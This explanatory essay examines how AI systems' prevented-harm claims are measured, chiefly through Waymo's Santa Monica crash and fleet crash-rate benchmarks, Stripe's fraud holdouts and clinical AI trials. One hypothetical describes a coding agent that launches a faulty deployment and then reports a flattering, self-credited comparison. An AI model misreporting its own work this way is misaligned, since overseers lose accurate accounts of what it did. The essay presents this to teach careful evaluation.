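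Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out behaviour such as "managing occlusions," which means taking care around things that block the view. They also say that readers should treat the comparison only as a test of how the software responds once a conflict has emerged. Waymo's post about Santa Monica did not include that warning, although the child in that incident had just come out from behind an SUV.

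The same study suggests that how the software drives before an emergency develops matters a great deal. Of the 36 simulated crashes that someone else had started and the software had some chance of avoiding, it avoided 20 without any emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing early, and another 12 by braking hard or swerving.

### Attentive or careful

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026) that Waymo should have used a careful and competent driver who adjusts to visible risks as its human comparison. At school drop-off, such a driver would have allowed for the risk of a child stepping out between cars before seeing her, whereas NIEON measures only what happens after she appears.

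Koopman raises the same objection to a statement by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Six days before the Santa Monica crash, a Zoox car hit the door of a parked vehicle as the driver was opening it, and the company said contact was unavoidable. He asks whether a careful driver would have expected the door to open, perhaps because someone had just parked, and slowed down or moved over in the lane.

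In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Koopman points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. He adds that a careful driver might have taken a different route. That suggestion is less convincing, because the car had gone to the school to drop off a passenger. A critic who starts the comparison early enough can call almost any crash avoidable, since the car could have been somewhere else.

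Waymo's best reply is that NIEON deliberately isolates one skill, reaction. If the modelled human could also choose a different speed, it would be unclear whether a better result came from the approach speed or the reaction. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* also describes the modelled driver as one who never gets tired or distracted and who "does not exist in the human population," so a real parent looking for a parking space might have reacted much later.

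Both points are fair, but neither answers Koopman's objection. A driver can be fully attentive and still pass a school too fast, so modelling a human with ideal attention doesn't correct for modelling the wrong speed. Koopman's argument is also incomplete, because he doesn't say how fast a careful driver would have gone. He wrote before the NTSB published its facts, and his description of a robot that drives obliviously at the posted limit doesn't fit a car doing 17 mph in a 25-mph zone.

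Regulators have faced the same difficulty. A United Nations regulation requires an automated car to limit risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could, and two computer models accompany it to help regulators decide which situations such a driver could have handled. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) examines those models. Applying Koopman's standard therefore still requires someone to define "careful" in numbers.

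Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA who now heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Axios that Waymo should release its video. She wanted to know, among other things, what the child was doing before emerging. The NTSB has footage from the car and from a school surveillance camera, and has answered part of her question in its account. But it hasn't said whether the Waymo's cameras could have picked up the girl, or an open door, a second or two sooner. If they could, the comparison should start at that earlier moment, which would give both the software and the human more time to stop.

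### The same crash at other speeds

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the approach. For a car braking at a constant rate,

$$v^2 = v_0^2 - 2ad,$$

where $v_0$ is the speed when braking starts, $v$ is the speed at impact, $a$ is the rate of braking and $d$ is the distance covered while braking. Suppose the Waymo and the modelled human both brake at 0.8 g, or about 7.85 m/s². Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.2 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2 metres. The human therefore starts braking 2.0 metres later, which at 17 mph is a delay of 0.27 seconds. On these assumptions, Waymo's whole claimed benefit comes from about a quarter of a second.

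If the same human driver approaches at 12 mph with the same extra delay, the car covers 1.4 metres before braking starts and has 1.8 metres left to slow down. It hits the girl at about 2 mph. The table gives the results for other speeds.

| Approach speed | Impact speed with Waymo's reaction | Impact speed with the attentive human's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 12 mph | 18 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph (Waymo's figure) | 14 mph (Waymo's figure) |
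| 15 mph | stops short | 11 mph |
| 13 mph | stops short | 6 mph |
| 12 mph | stops short | 2 mph |

The impact speeds don't depend on the choice of 0.8 g, because weaker or stronger brakes would change the distances and the delay by the same factor.

This is an illustration, not a reconstruction of the crash. It treats Waymo's rounded speeds as exact and assumes the Waymo would have begun braking at the same spot whatever its speed. In fact, even fast software takes a moment to react, and a slower car travels less far in that moment, so the table makes slow drivers look slightly worse than it should and fast drivers slightly better.

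It also ignores changes in timing. The girl was crossing from the car's left and had almost reached its right-hand edge, so a car arriving a fraction of a second later might have missed her. A car several seconds ahead would have passed before she stepped out, however badly it was driven. This kind of chance affects any single crash, which is a reason not to conclude much from one.

Even so, the table shows that the two sides disagree about how fast the human driver in the comparison should be going. An attentive human approaching at 13 mph would have hit the girl about as gently as the Waymo did, so the comparison favours Waymo's car if the human would have been going faster than that and the human if slower. Koopman presumably thinks a careful driver would have been slower. But plenty of real drivers would have been faster, since 25 mph was legal, and a comparison with them would make Waymo's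 car look better than it did in Waymo's own post.

The result is less sensitive to the human's reaction time. The human approaching at 17 mph would hit the girl at about 12 mph if the extra delay were 0.17 seconds instead of 0.27, and at 16 mph if it were 0.37 seconds. To match the Waymo from the same speed, a person would have to react and brake as quickly as the software, which seems unlikely.

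Waymo's figures therefore support a narrower claim than the one it made. Once the girl appeared, the car probably hit her more gently than an attentive human would have from the same speed and position. But the "Waymo Driver" that Waymo credited had also set that speed. If the car in the table approaches at 15 mph, the speed limit 40 feet earlier, and reacts as the software did, it stops before it reaches her.

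### Testing a claim about one incident

Anyone making a claim like Waymo's should specify when the imagined history departs from the real one. How early that must be depends on how the claim is worded. For a claim about the car's reaction, the histories can diverge when the girl appears, but for a claim about the whole system, they must diverge before the system made any choice that affected the outcome, including its speed.

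The claim should also include a specific comparison case. "A human driver" is too vague, because comparing with an average, an attentive or a careful driver can produce different answers. It helps to choose the comparison before the incident. Waymo deserves some credit for this, since it published NIEON years before the crash and can't have designed it to suit that crash. In 2018, by contrast, Waymo used a replay of its own software to argue that a test driver caused a crash.

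The next step is to vary the moment and the comparison case, and report how the answer changes. The most useful result is often the point where the benefit disappears, such as the approach speed of 13 mph in Santa Monica. Readers can then judge which side of that point a reasonable comparison falls on.

The developer should publish the inputs. For the Santa Monica incident, these would include the video, the car's speed from the turn onward, the moment its sensors first detected the girl, and the response time NIEON assigned to the human. Waymo's post gave three speeds and an account of what happened.

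The same procedure works for software agents. Suppose a coding agent deploys new versions of the software for an online shop that takes 1,000 orders a minute. The agent sends half of all orders to a new version that turns out to charge customers twice. Two minutes later, it notices the double charges and restores the old version. It reports that it stopped a faulty deployment and that an attentive engineer would have needed ten minutes to do so.

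The agent's figures imply that it prevented 4,000 double charges, because 1,000 customers paid twice and 5,000 would have done so with the engineer in its place. But that comparison begins when the double charges do, so the imagined engineer, like NIEON, starts from the situation the agent created. A careful engineer might have sent only 1 percent of orders to the new version at first.

| Who stops the deployment | Double charges, starting with half of orders | Double charges, starting with 1 percent of orders |
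|---|---|---|
| The agent, after 2 minutes | 1,000 | 20 |
| An automatic monitor, after 3 minutes | 1,500 | 30 |
| An attentive engineer, after 10 minutes | 5,000 | 100 |

Compared with the careful engineer, the agent caused 900 extra double charges. The engineer might take longer to notice a problem that affects only ten orders a minute, but it would take 100 minutes to cause as many double charges as the agent did in two. If the shop already had a monitor that would have restored the old version after three minutes, the agent's quick reaction prevented 500 double charges, not 4,000.

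To check the claim, an outsider would need the deployment log with its timestamps, the share of orders sent to the new version, the count of double charges and the monitor's settings. Engineers could also repeat the deployment on a test copy of the shop, using recorded orders and different starting shares. The ten-minute figure for the engineer is especially suspect because it came from the agent. It could be checked against the shop's records of how long its engineers usually took in earlier faulty deployments.

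## Estimating prevented harm from incident rates

Chance has a large effect on any single crash, but it matters less and less as the miles add up. A developer with a large fleet can therefore ask how many harms human drivers would have had over the same distance, without working out what would have happened in each case. The estimate is

$$\text{net prevented harm} = (\text{comparison rate} \times \text{exposure}) - \text{observed harms}.$$

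Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, which for cars usually means miles driven. Estimating prevented harm from incident rates uses Holland's statistical solution without the randomization. Nobody randomly assigned trips to Waymo's cars and to human drivers, so the comparison rate has to come from other drivers on the road, and most of the arguments are about that rate.

### Waymo's figures

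Waymo keeps a running comparison of this kind on its website. Through December 2025, its cars had driven 170.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo puts their rate at 0.71 injury crashes per million miles and the human rate at 3.90. Over that distance, human drivers would have had 3.90 × 170.7 ≈ 666 injury crashes, while Waymo's cars had 0.71 × 170.7 ≈ 121. The difference is 545, but Waymo reports 544 because it uses unrounded rates. The count includes any crash that injured someone, inside or outside the Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

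The latest figures run through June 2026. The expected and observed numbers in the table are back-calculated from the rates and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| | Miles (millions) | Expected with human drivers | Observed with Waymo | Fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes, through December 2025 | 170.7 | 666 | 121 | 544 |
| Injury crashes, through June 2026 | 271.3 | 1,023 | 182 | 841 |
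| Serious-injury crashes, through December 2025 | 170.7 | 38 | 3 | 35 |
| Serious-injury crashes, through June 2026 | 271.3 | 58 | 3 | 55 |

A serious-injury crash is one in which police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. Waymo's count of these crashes apparently stayed at three while its cars drove another 100 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 20 over that distance. The unchanged count could well be right, since Waymo's cars would have had only about two at their earlier rate. But Waymo counts a serious-injury crash only once it has the police report, and marks the others "unknown", so the count may still rise.

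Waymo (2026) wrote in March that its system was "preventing approximately one serious-injury crash every 8 days." The arithmetic is roughly right. Thirty-five fewer crashes in 170.7 million miles is about 0.2 per million miles, or one every eight or nine days at a little over 4 million miles a week. But this is an average, and nobody could identify which crash Waymo prevented in a given week.

### What each adjustment does

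The human figures come from police reports, and police never hear about many small collisions. Waymo has to report much more minor ones under the Standing General Order, the NHTSA rule on reporting crashes that involve automated driving. In 41 percent of the collisions it reported (excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Waymo therefore compares only outcomes that both sources record fairly well, such as injuries and airbag deployments. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. As a result, a Waymo that made two other cars collide without being hit itself would not appear in the figures.

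Police miss some injury crashes too. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. Without this correction the human rate is 3.90 × 0.68 ≈ 2.65 per million miles, and the estimate through December 2025 becomes

$$2.65 \times 170.7 - 121 \approx 332.$$

Without the correction, the reduction is 73 percent instead of 82, so nearly two-fifths of the 544 crashes depend on it. Some correction is reasonable, because Waymo must report any alleged injury, while human drivers with minor injuries may not report a crash. But the 32 percent figure is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may differ in its cities. Its serious-injury and airbag comparisons use no correction.

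Crowded districts also have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo weights the human rate in each small area by the number of miles its own cars drive there. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo employees, reports that once Waymo's commercial service covered all of San Francisco, the human rate weighted this way was more than 30 percent above the county average. San Francisco had 31 percent of Waymo's miles through December 2025 but about two-thirds of the 544 crashes. If the weighting raised the human injury rate there by 30 percent, it added about 92 crashes to the estimate.

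Waymo excludes freeways from the human rate because its driverless cars have done little freeway driving. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would make the human drivers look better for a reason unrelated to skill. Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. If its cars drive more at night, when crash rates are higher, the comparison makes them look less safe than they are.

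The main comparison also doesn't adjust for the age of the vehicles. Waymo's cars are fairly new, and new cars have features such as automatic emergency braking that prevent crashes whoever is driving. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined this with insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models. This implies that the recent models had about 20 percent fewer claims than the average vehicle. A human rate 20 percent lower would reduce the 544 to about 411.

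| Comparison, through December 2025 | Injury crashes expected | Fewer with Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's method | 666 | 544 |
| Without the location weighting in San Francisco (assumed to be 30 percent) | 573 | 452 |
| With recent vehicles (assumed to have 20 percent fewer crashes) | 533 | 411 |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 453 | 332 |
| All three changes together | 312 | 191 |

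The last row is too strict a test, because it drops the first and third adjustments, which make the comparison fairer. Even in that row, Waymo's cars have 61 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The benefit would disappear only if the human rate were less than a fifth of Waymo's figure.

The remaining source of uncertainty is chance. Waymo treats crashes as a Poisson process, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events, in which a count of $n$ typically varies by about $\sqrt{n}$. With 121 injury crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying number is about 100 to 145, so the estimate of crashes prevented ranges from 521 to 565, a much narrower range than the one in the table. With three serious-injury crashes, the interval is 0.6 to 8.8, so the estimate of crashes prevented ranges from 29 to 37.

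A count of zero also has an interval, from 0 to 3.7. Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes in Austin, where human drivers would have had about 3.6. Austin's zero is therefore just compatible with no improvement, and it is informative only when combined with results from the other cities.

### The RAVE checklist

In January 2024, researchers from universities, insurers and self-driving companies met in Washington to agree on how to do such studies. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), short for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, sets out the fifteen recommendations that resulted. Four of its fifteen authors worked for Waymo and two for its rival Cruise, but two came from IIHS, an American research institute funded by car insurers, and others from universities. The group presents the list as good practice rather than as rules. An international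 standard based partly on it is in preparation.

The first recommendation, to make the two data sets compatible, is probably the most important. A common mistake is to divide the number of human crashes by the miles driven. If two cars drive 100 miles each and then hit each other, that gives one crash per 200 miles, although each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi fleet's rate includes every fleet car that crashes, so the human rate has to include every car too. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes instead of cars makes human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

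When an assumption is doubtful, Scanlon and colleagues advise researchers to show how the result changes under different assumptions, or else to choose the one that makes the automated system look worse. They suggest giving results both with and without the correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's headline injury figure includes only the corrected version, although readers can calculate the other from what Waymo publishes. Scanlon and colleagues also warn against inferring a system's effect on severe crashes from its effect on minor ones, because the two often have different causes. They recommend stating rates as crashes per mile because miles per crash can mislead. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, while going from 750,000 to 1 million, also a gain of 250,000 miles, cuts it by only a quarter.

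A company that follows the checklist can still choose when to publish and which of many comparisons to put first. In their later paper, the Waymo researchers recommend announcing the human benchmarks and the reporting period in advance, ideally before the fleet has driven many miles. Waymo published its benchmarks in 2024, when its fleet had driven only a small part of its current total miles.

### Outside assessments

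The most thorough outside check is *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). To account for differences in reporting, they removed from the automated total the crashes that nobody would normally report, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known name. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent.

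Sixty-four of these crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, which drove about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Their injury crash rate was 0.28 per million miles, 81 percent lower than the human rate of 1.49.

The 81 percent is almost identical to Waymo's 82, but the estimates of crashes prevented differ widely. Waymo's cars have 1.2 fewer injury crashes per million miles by the IIHS rates and 3.2 fewer by Waymo's. Over 170.7 million miles, that is about 207 crashes prevented instead of 544. The periods and the mix of cities differ, but most of the gap probably comes from method. Teoh and colleagues didn't correct for unreported crashes, judged that police would probably not have heard about people who complained of pain and then left, and took human rates from the whole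 urbanized area around each city. They found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco area, while Waymo's figure, weighted towards the streets its cars use, is 7.47. Choices that raise or lower both rates in the same proportion change the number of crashes prevented but not the percentage, so the percentage is more reliable.

The check is only partly independent, because the mileage came from Waymo and the companies wrote the crash descriptions. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to code such descriptions and compared the results with the separate data fields in the same reports. In 18 percent of crashes with an airbag deployment, the model classified the crash as one where nobody would have called the police, because the description never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided this problem by using the airbag field directly,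 but they relied on the descriptions for much else.

Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 were empty and so had no occupants to injure. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28 percent of driverless crashes and 66 percent of human ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap between driverless and human crashes. These percentages measure how bad crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82 percent, as much as injury crashes did. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the benefit is an illusion, but some of the benefit still comes from having fewer people in the car, which does reduce injuries but isn't evidence of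 better driving.

A second problem is that the basic estimate assumes a human would have driven every mile that Waymo's cars drove, including the miles they drove empty. If someone leaves their own car at home and takes a robotaxi, the robotaxi's empty trip to collect them is extra driving. If 30 percent of Waymo's miles were extra, human drivers would have had 466 injury crashes instead of 666, and the number prevented would fall to 345. Waymo says its service would have to increase total driving by over 80 percent to cause a net increase in crashes. Its own figures imply a higher threshold, since its cars could drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. But a ride that replaces a bus trip or a walk may not replace any human driving.

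Critics of the benchmark object that it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider the comparison legitimate but say that beating this average does not make a car "safe". Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. That is a fair defence as long as nobody quotes the estimate as a comparison with a good driver. Slower roads may also explain some of the difference in injuries. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes.

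The evidence is weakest for deaths. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so about six would be expected over 271.3 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful test and doesn't report deaths separately. If its cars had been in two fatal crashes, the interval would run from 0.2 to 7.2 crashes, which includes the six expected for human drivers.

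The evidence also covers only one company. Other operators publish little or no mileage data, and the federal order doesn't require them to, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey concluded in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the current data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

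### Fewer crashes is a net figure

Waymo's 544 is the number of crashes its cars prevented minus the number they caused. Human drivers would probably have avoided some of the 121 injury crashes that Waymo's cars had, but the published rates don't show how many. If human drivers would have avoided all 121, Waymo's cars prevented 666 crashes and caused 121. If human drivers would have had all 121 too, the cars prevented about 545 and caused none.

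The same reasoning works for any safeguard. Suppose a company's software agents do harm in 10 percent of tasks of a certain kind, and in 4 percent once the company adds a safeguard. Out of 1,000 tasks, let $S$ be the number the safeguard saves, $C$ the number in which it causes a harm that would not otherwise have happened, and $B$ the number that go wrong either way. Then

$$S + B = 100, \qquad C + B = 40, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S - C = 60.$$

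The net figure is exactly 60, but two equations can't determine three unknowns. None of the three can be negative, so $B$ is between 0 and 40. Since $S = 100 - B$ and $C = 40 - B$, the safeguard saved between 60 and 100 tasks and newly harmed between 0 and 40.

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general result. If $p_0$ is the share of cases with harm when the safeguard is absent and $p_1$ the share when it is present, then

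$$\max(0,\; p_0 - p_1) \;\le\; \text{share saved} \;\le\; \min(p_0,\; 1 - p_1).$$

With incident rates of 0.10 and 0.04, the bounds are 0.06 and 0.10. These bounds are provably as tight as possible without further assumptions, so a larger study of the same kind would not narrow them.

The difference matters for choosing between safeguards. The two treatments that Richens, Beard and Thompson imagine have the same net effect, so anyone who looks only at survival has no reason to prefer either, although one kills patients who would have lived. The researchers propose giving harm extra weight. If a death the treatment causes counts even slightly more than one it prevents, the treatment that kills nobody is better.

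*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows how data on the characteristics of each case can narrow the bounds. Suppose that half of the 1,000 tasks involve deleting files, and the safeguard cuts the rate of harm in those from 20 percent to zero. The other half involve updating databases, and the safeguard raises the rate in those from zero to 8 percent because it interrupts updates halfway through. The overall rate still falls from 10 percent to 4, but the breakdown shows that the safeguard prevented harm in exactly 100 tasks and caused it in exactly 40. The company should keep the safeguard for deletions and switch it off for updates, which it could not have learned from the overall rate alone.

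### From a rate to a single case

Rates can support a claim about some individual cases. If a task went wrong while the safeguard was off, the probability that the safeguard would have prevented the failure is at least 60 percent, because it would have prevented between 60 and 100 of every 100 such failures. Tian and Pearl write this minimum as $1 - 1/RR$, where $RR$ is the relative risk, here 10 percent divided by 4 percent, or 2.5. When the relative risk is above 2, the safeguard would more likely than not have prevented the failure. American courts have often used the same threshold to decide whether a chemical or drug caused someone's illness.

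Developers and agents usually boast about tasks that ended safely with the safeguard on. The safeguard saved between 60 and 100 of these 960 tasks, so the probability that it saved any particular one is only about 6 to 10 percent. It may have caused anywhere from none to all of the 40 failures that happened with it on, so we can't tell from the rates whether to blame it for any of them.

These probabilities hold only if the tasks with and without the safeguard were otherwise alike, as they would be in a randomized trial. Treating the minimum of 60 percent as an exact figure also requires assuming that the safeguard never causes harm. The probabilities apply only when nothing more is known about the particular case. If the log shows that a command would have deleted an empty test folder, the safeguard prevented no harm, whatever the average. Similarly, Waymo's fleet-wide record can't show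 whether a human driver would have hit the girl in Santa Monica harder.

### What software agents lack

Nobody can yet produce an estimate like Waymo's for software agents, and the first obstacle is choosing a unit of exposure. Exposure for cars is measured in miles, but an agent's could be measured in tasks, commands, hours or money spent, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 tasks in a year and lose data in 20 of them, while its engineers complete 10,000 tasks and lose data in 4. Per task, the agents lose data half as often. But if an average agent task would take an engineer 15 minutes, and an average engineer's task takes an hour, then the agents lose data twice as often for the same amount of work, measured in engineer hours.

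| | Agents | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Data losses | 20 | 4 |
| Tasks | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Data losses per 10,000 tasks | 2 | 4 |
| Hours of engineer's work | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| Data losses per 10,000 hours of work | 8 | 4 |

Per hour of work, the agents are twice as dangerous. Scanlon and colleagues' paper on scientific consensus cites an insurers' rule that the unit should be directly proportional to the expected loss, objective, and cheap to verify. Neither unit in the table clearly qualifies, because a short task on a live database can be riskier than a week's work on a test copy. A company should at least choose its unit before it sees the results and publish enough data for readers to try another.

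The second obstacle is the lack of a human rate for the same tasks. Although police departments have recorded crashes for decades, Waymo found no public data from which to calculate a crash rate for taxi drivers. Most companies have no record of how often their engineers delete the wrong table, let alone how often this happens on the kinds of tasks that agents now do. If a company gives agents the easier tasks, its engineers' overall error rate will be too high a benchmark, just as a human crash rate from dense streets would be too high for a car that drives only in quiet suburbs.

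Finally, no rule like NHTSA's order requires companies to report every data loss or outage involving an agent. Waymo can't leave an injury crash out of its count without breaking a federal rule, and other people at the scene could expose the omission. A company that reports on its own agents decides what counts as an incident, and outsiders often wouldn't notice if it left one out. Each harm that the company fails to count adds one to the number it appears to have prevented.

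## Measuring prevention by experiment

A company with no human error rate to compare its agents with can create its own comparison by leaving the safeguard off in randomly chosen cases and counting what goes wrong in them. This is Holland's statistical solution, with the randomization that crash-rate comparisons lack. The company could instead run the safeguard without letting it act, or try the blocked actions in a copy of the system.

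| Design | What it measures | What it costs | Where it is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomizing users or sites: some get the safeguard, others don't | Net prevented harm, including the effect of people working differently | Large samples, months of waiting, and harm in the unprotected group | Where good evidence already shows that the safeguard prevents serious harm |
| Holdout: a random share of flagged cases goes through | The share of blocked cases that would have done harm | Every harm among the released cases | Where a single released case could be ruinous or irreversible |
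| Silent running: the system records what it would have done but doesn't act | How often it would act, and how often it would be right | Any harm that the live system would have stopped | Where nothing else guards against the same serious harm |
| Replay: engineers run blocked actions in an isolated copy | What the action itself does | Storage and engineers' time | Where the copy can still reach the outside world or exposes private data |

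### Releasing a random share of flagged payments

Stripe processes payments for online businesses and uses a machine-learning model to score each payment for fraud. Manapat's 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, explained that once the model blocked a payment, nobody found out whether it was fraudulent. If a shop complained that Stripe was turning away good customers, Stripe couldn't tell how often that happened. Its solution was to let through a small random share of the high-scoring payments and see which ones the cardholders later disputed.

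Suppose the model flags 1,000 payments. Stripe releases 50 of them at random, and 20 turn out to be fraudulent. The best estimate of the number of frauds among the 950 blocked payments is

$$950 \times \frac{20}{50} = 380.$$

The 95 percent interval for the fraudulent share is

$$0.40 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{50}} = 0.40 \pm 0.14,$$

so the model prevented somewhere between about 250 and 510 frauds. The same 50 payments show what the blocking cost, since about 570 of the 950 blocked customers were honest.

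The main advantage of a holdout is that it measures the whole chain from block to harm at once, so nobody has to estimate several shares and multiply them. A released payment still has to get past the customer's bank and any checks the shop makes, so the 40 percent already excludes frauds that something else would have stopped.

The holdout can miscount prevented fraud. Cardholders can take weeks to notice a fraud, so Manapat allows about 60 days for disputes to arrive, but a fraud that nobody ever notices still counts as an honest payment. If a thief's card fails at one shop and the thief then uses it at another, the holdout would count the first payment as a prevented fraud even though the cardholder still gets robbed.

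Precision is expensive. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many releases, which in this example means 200 payments and about 80 frauds. Manapat's own illustration is on a larger scale. Out of a million payments, 100,000 score above the cut-off, Stripe releases 5,000, and 4,000 of those are fraudulent. That implies about 76,000 frauds among the 95,000 it blocked, give or take only 1,000 or so. Another 10,000 frauds score below the cut-off and go through, so the model flags 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89 percent. (He made these numbers up. Stripe's *How we built it* puts real fraud at about 1 in 1,000 payments.)

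### When some cases are likelier to go through

Releasing every flagged payment with the same probability wastes money. A payment with the maximum score is almost certainly fraudulent, so Stripe learns little by letting it through, while one just above the cut-off could easily be legitimate. Manapat therefore recommends releasing many payments near the cut-off and very few at the top, perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. He suggests treating the fraud this lets through as a budget, such as $10,000 a month.

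The released payments are then no longer a fair sample of the flagged ones, and the analyst has to correct for that by weighting. If payment $i$ had probability $p_i$ of release, and $y_i$ is 1 for a fraud and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of frauds among all flagged payments is

$$\sum_{i \text{ released}} \frac{y_i}{p_i}.$$

A fraud that had a 1 percent chance of release stands for 100 frauds, namely itself and 99 that stayed blocked.

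| | Flagged | Chance of release | Released | Fraudulent | Estimated frauds among all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores near the cut-off | 600 | 8% | 48 | 12 | 12 ÷ 0.08 = 150 |
| High scores | 400 | 1% | 4 | 4 | 4 ÷ 0.01 = 400 |

The total is 550 frauds, 16 of which went through, so the model prevented about 534. Without the weights, an analyst would conclude from the 16 frauds in 52 released payments that 31 percent of flagged payments were fraudulent, when the better estimate is 55 percent.

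The weights also make the estimate sensitive to single payments. If one of the four high-scoring payments had been honest, the total would have dropped from 550 to 450. Manapat showed that Stripe's running estimates fluctuated because a single payment with a weight of 10,000 could enter or leave the 90-day window.

The method also assumes cases are independent, and Manapat points out that payments often aren't. A thief whose card fails may try it ten more times. He suggests releasing or blocking the whole checkout session. A company testing a safeguard on software agents should likewise randomize whole tasks, since a blocked agent may retry.

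### Fewer errors in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician can then ignore the advice.

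*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool then rated the records of 5,666 visits for errors. The error rates in the table cover the main study period, which began in March, and are back-calculated from the published reductions.

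| | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with a diagnostic error | about 35% | about 29% | 16% fewer |
| Visits with a treatment error | about 57% | about 49% | 13% fewer |
| Patients not feeling better about a week later | 4.3% | 3.8% | not statistically significant |

Korom and colleagues calculate that using the tool throughout Penda would avert diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. The number of harms averted must be far smaller. If more than half of patients received flawed treatment and only about 4 percent still felt unwell a week later, most of the errors did little damage in that time, probably because most of these illnesses clear up on their own.

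The patient outcomes are weak evidence in either direction. Only about 39 percent of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were also less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9 percent versus 12.3 percent), which suggests that this decision depended partly on whether they got the medicine they wanted. The error ratings have problems too. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only somewhat better than chance on whether it contained an error. They were judging written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

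A second trial in the same network measured harm directly. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, with funding from the Gates Foundation, and reported the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a patient returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering from a missed diagnosis. An expert panel again found better diagnoses and treatment plans with the tool, but treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had it and 2.0 percent of those whose clinicians did not.

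After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the result reversed, and the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool (95 percent interval: 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher). The adjustment matters because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and only 401 to the group without it. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, with an effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

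Clinicians can still be right about individual cases. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. If the tool catches one such defect in a few thousand visits, that would matter a great deal to a few families but would hardly show in the results of a trial this size.

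### Trials that counted deaths and missed cancers

The clearest success among recent trials is CONCERN, a hospital warning system. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the system calculates an hourly risk score from how often nurses check on a patient, since they tend to check more often when they are worried. NEJM Journal Watch reports that investigators randomized 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In the units with the system, 0.55 percent of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95 percent in the other units, a difference of one death for every 250 patients. Deaths are a much better measure than errors in notes, and randomizing whole units allowed for any change in how staff worked.

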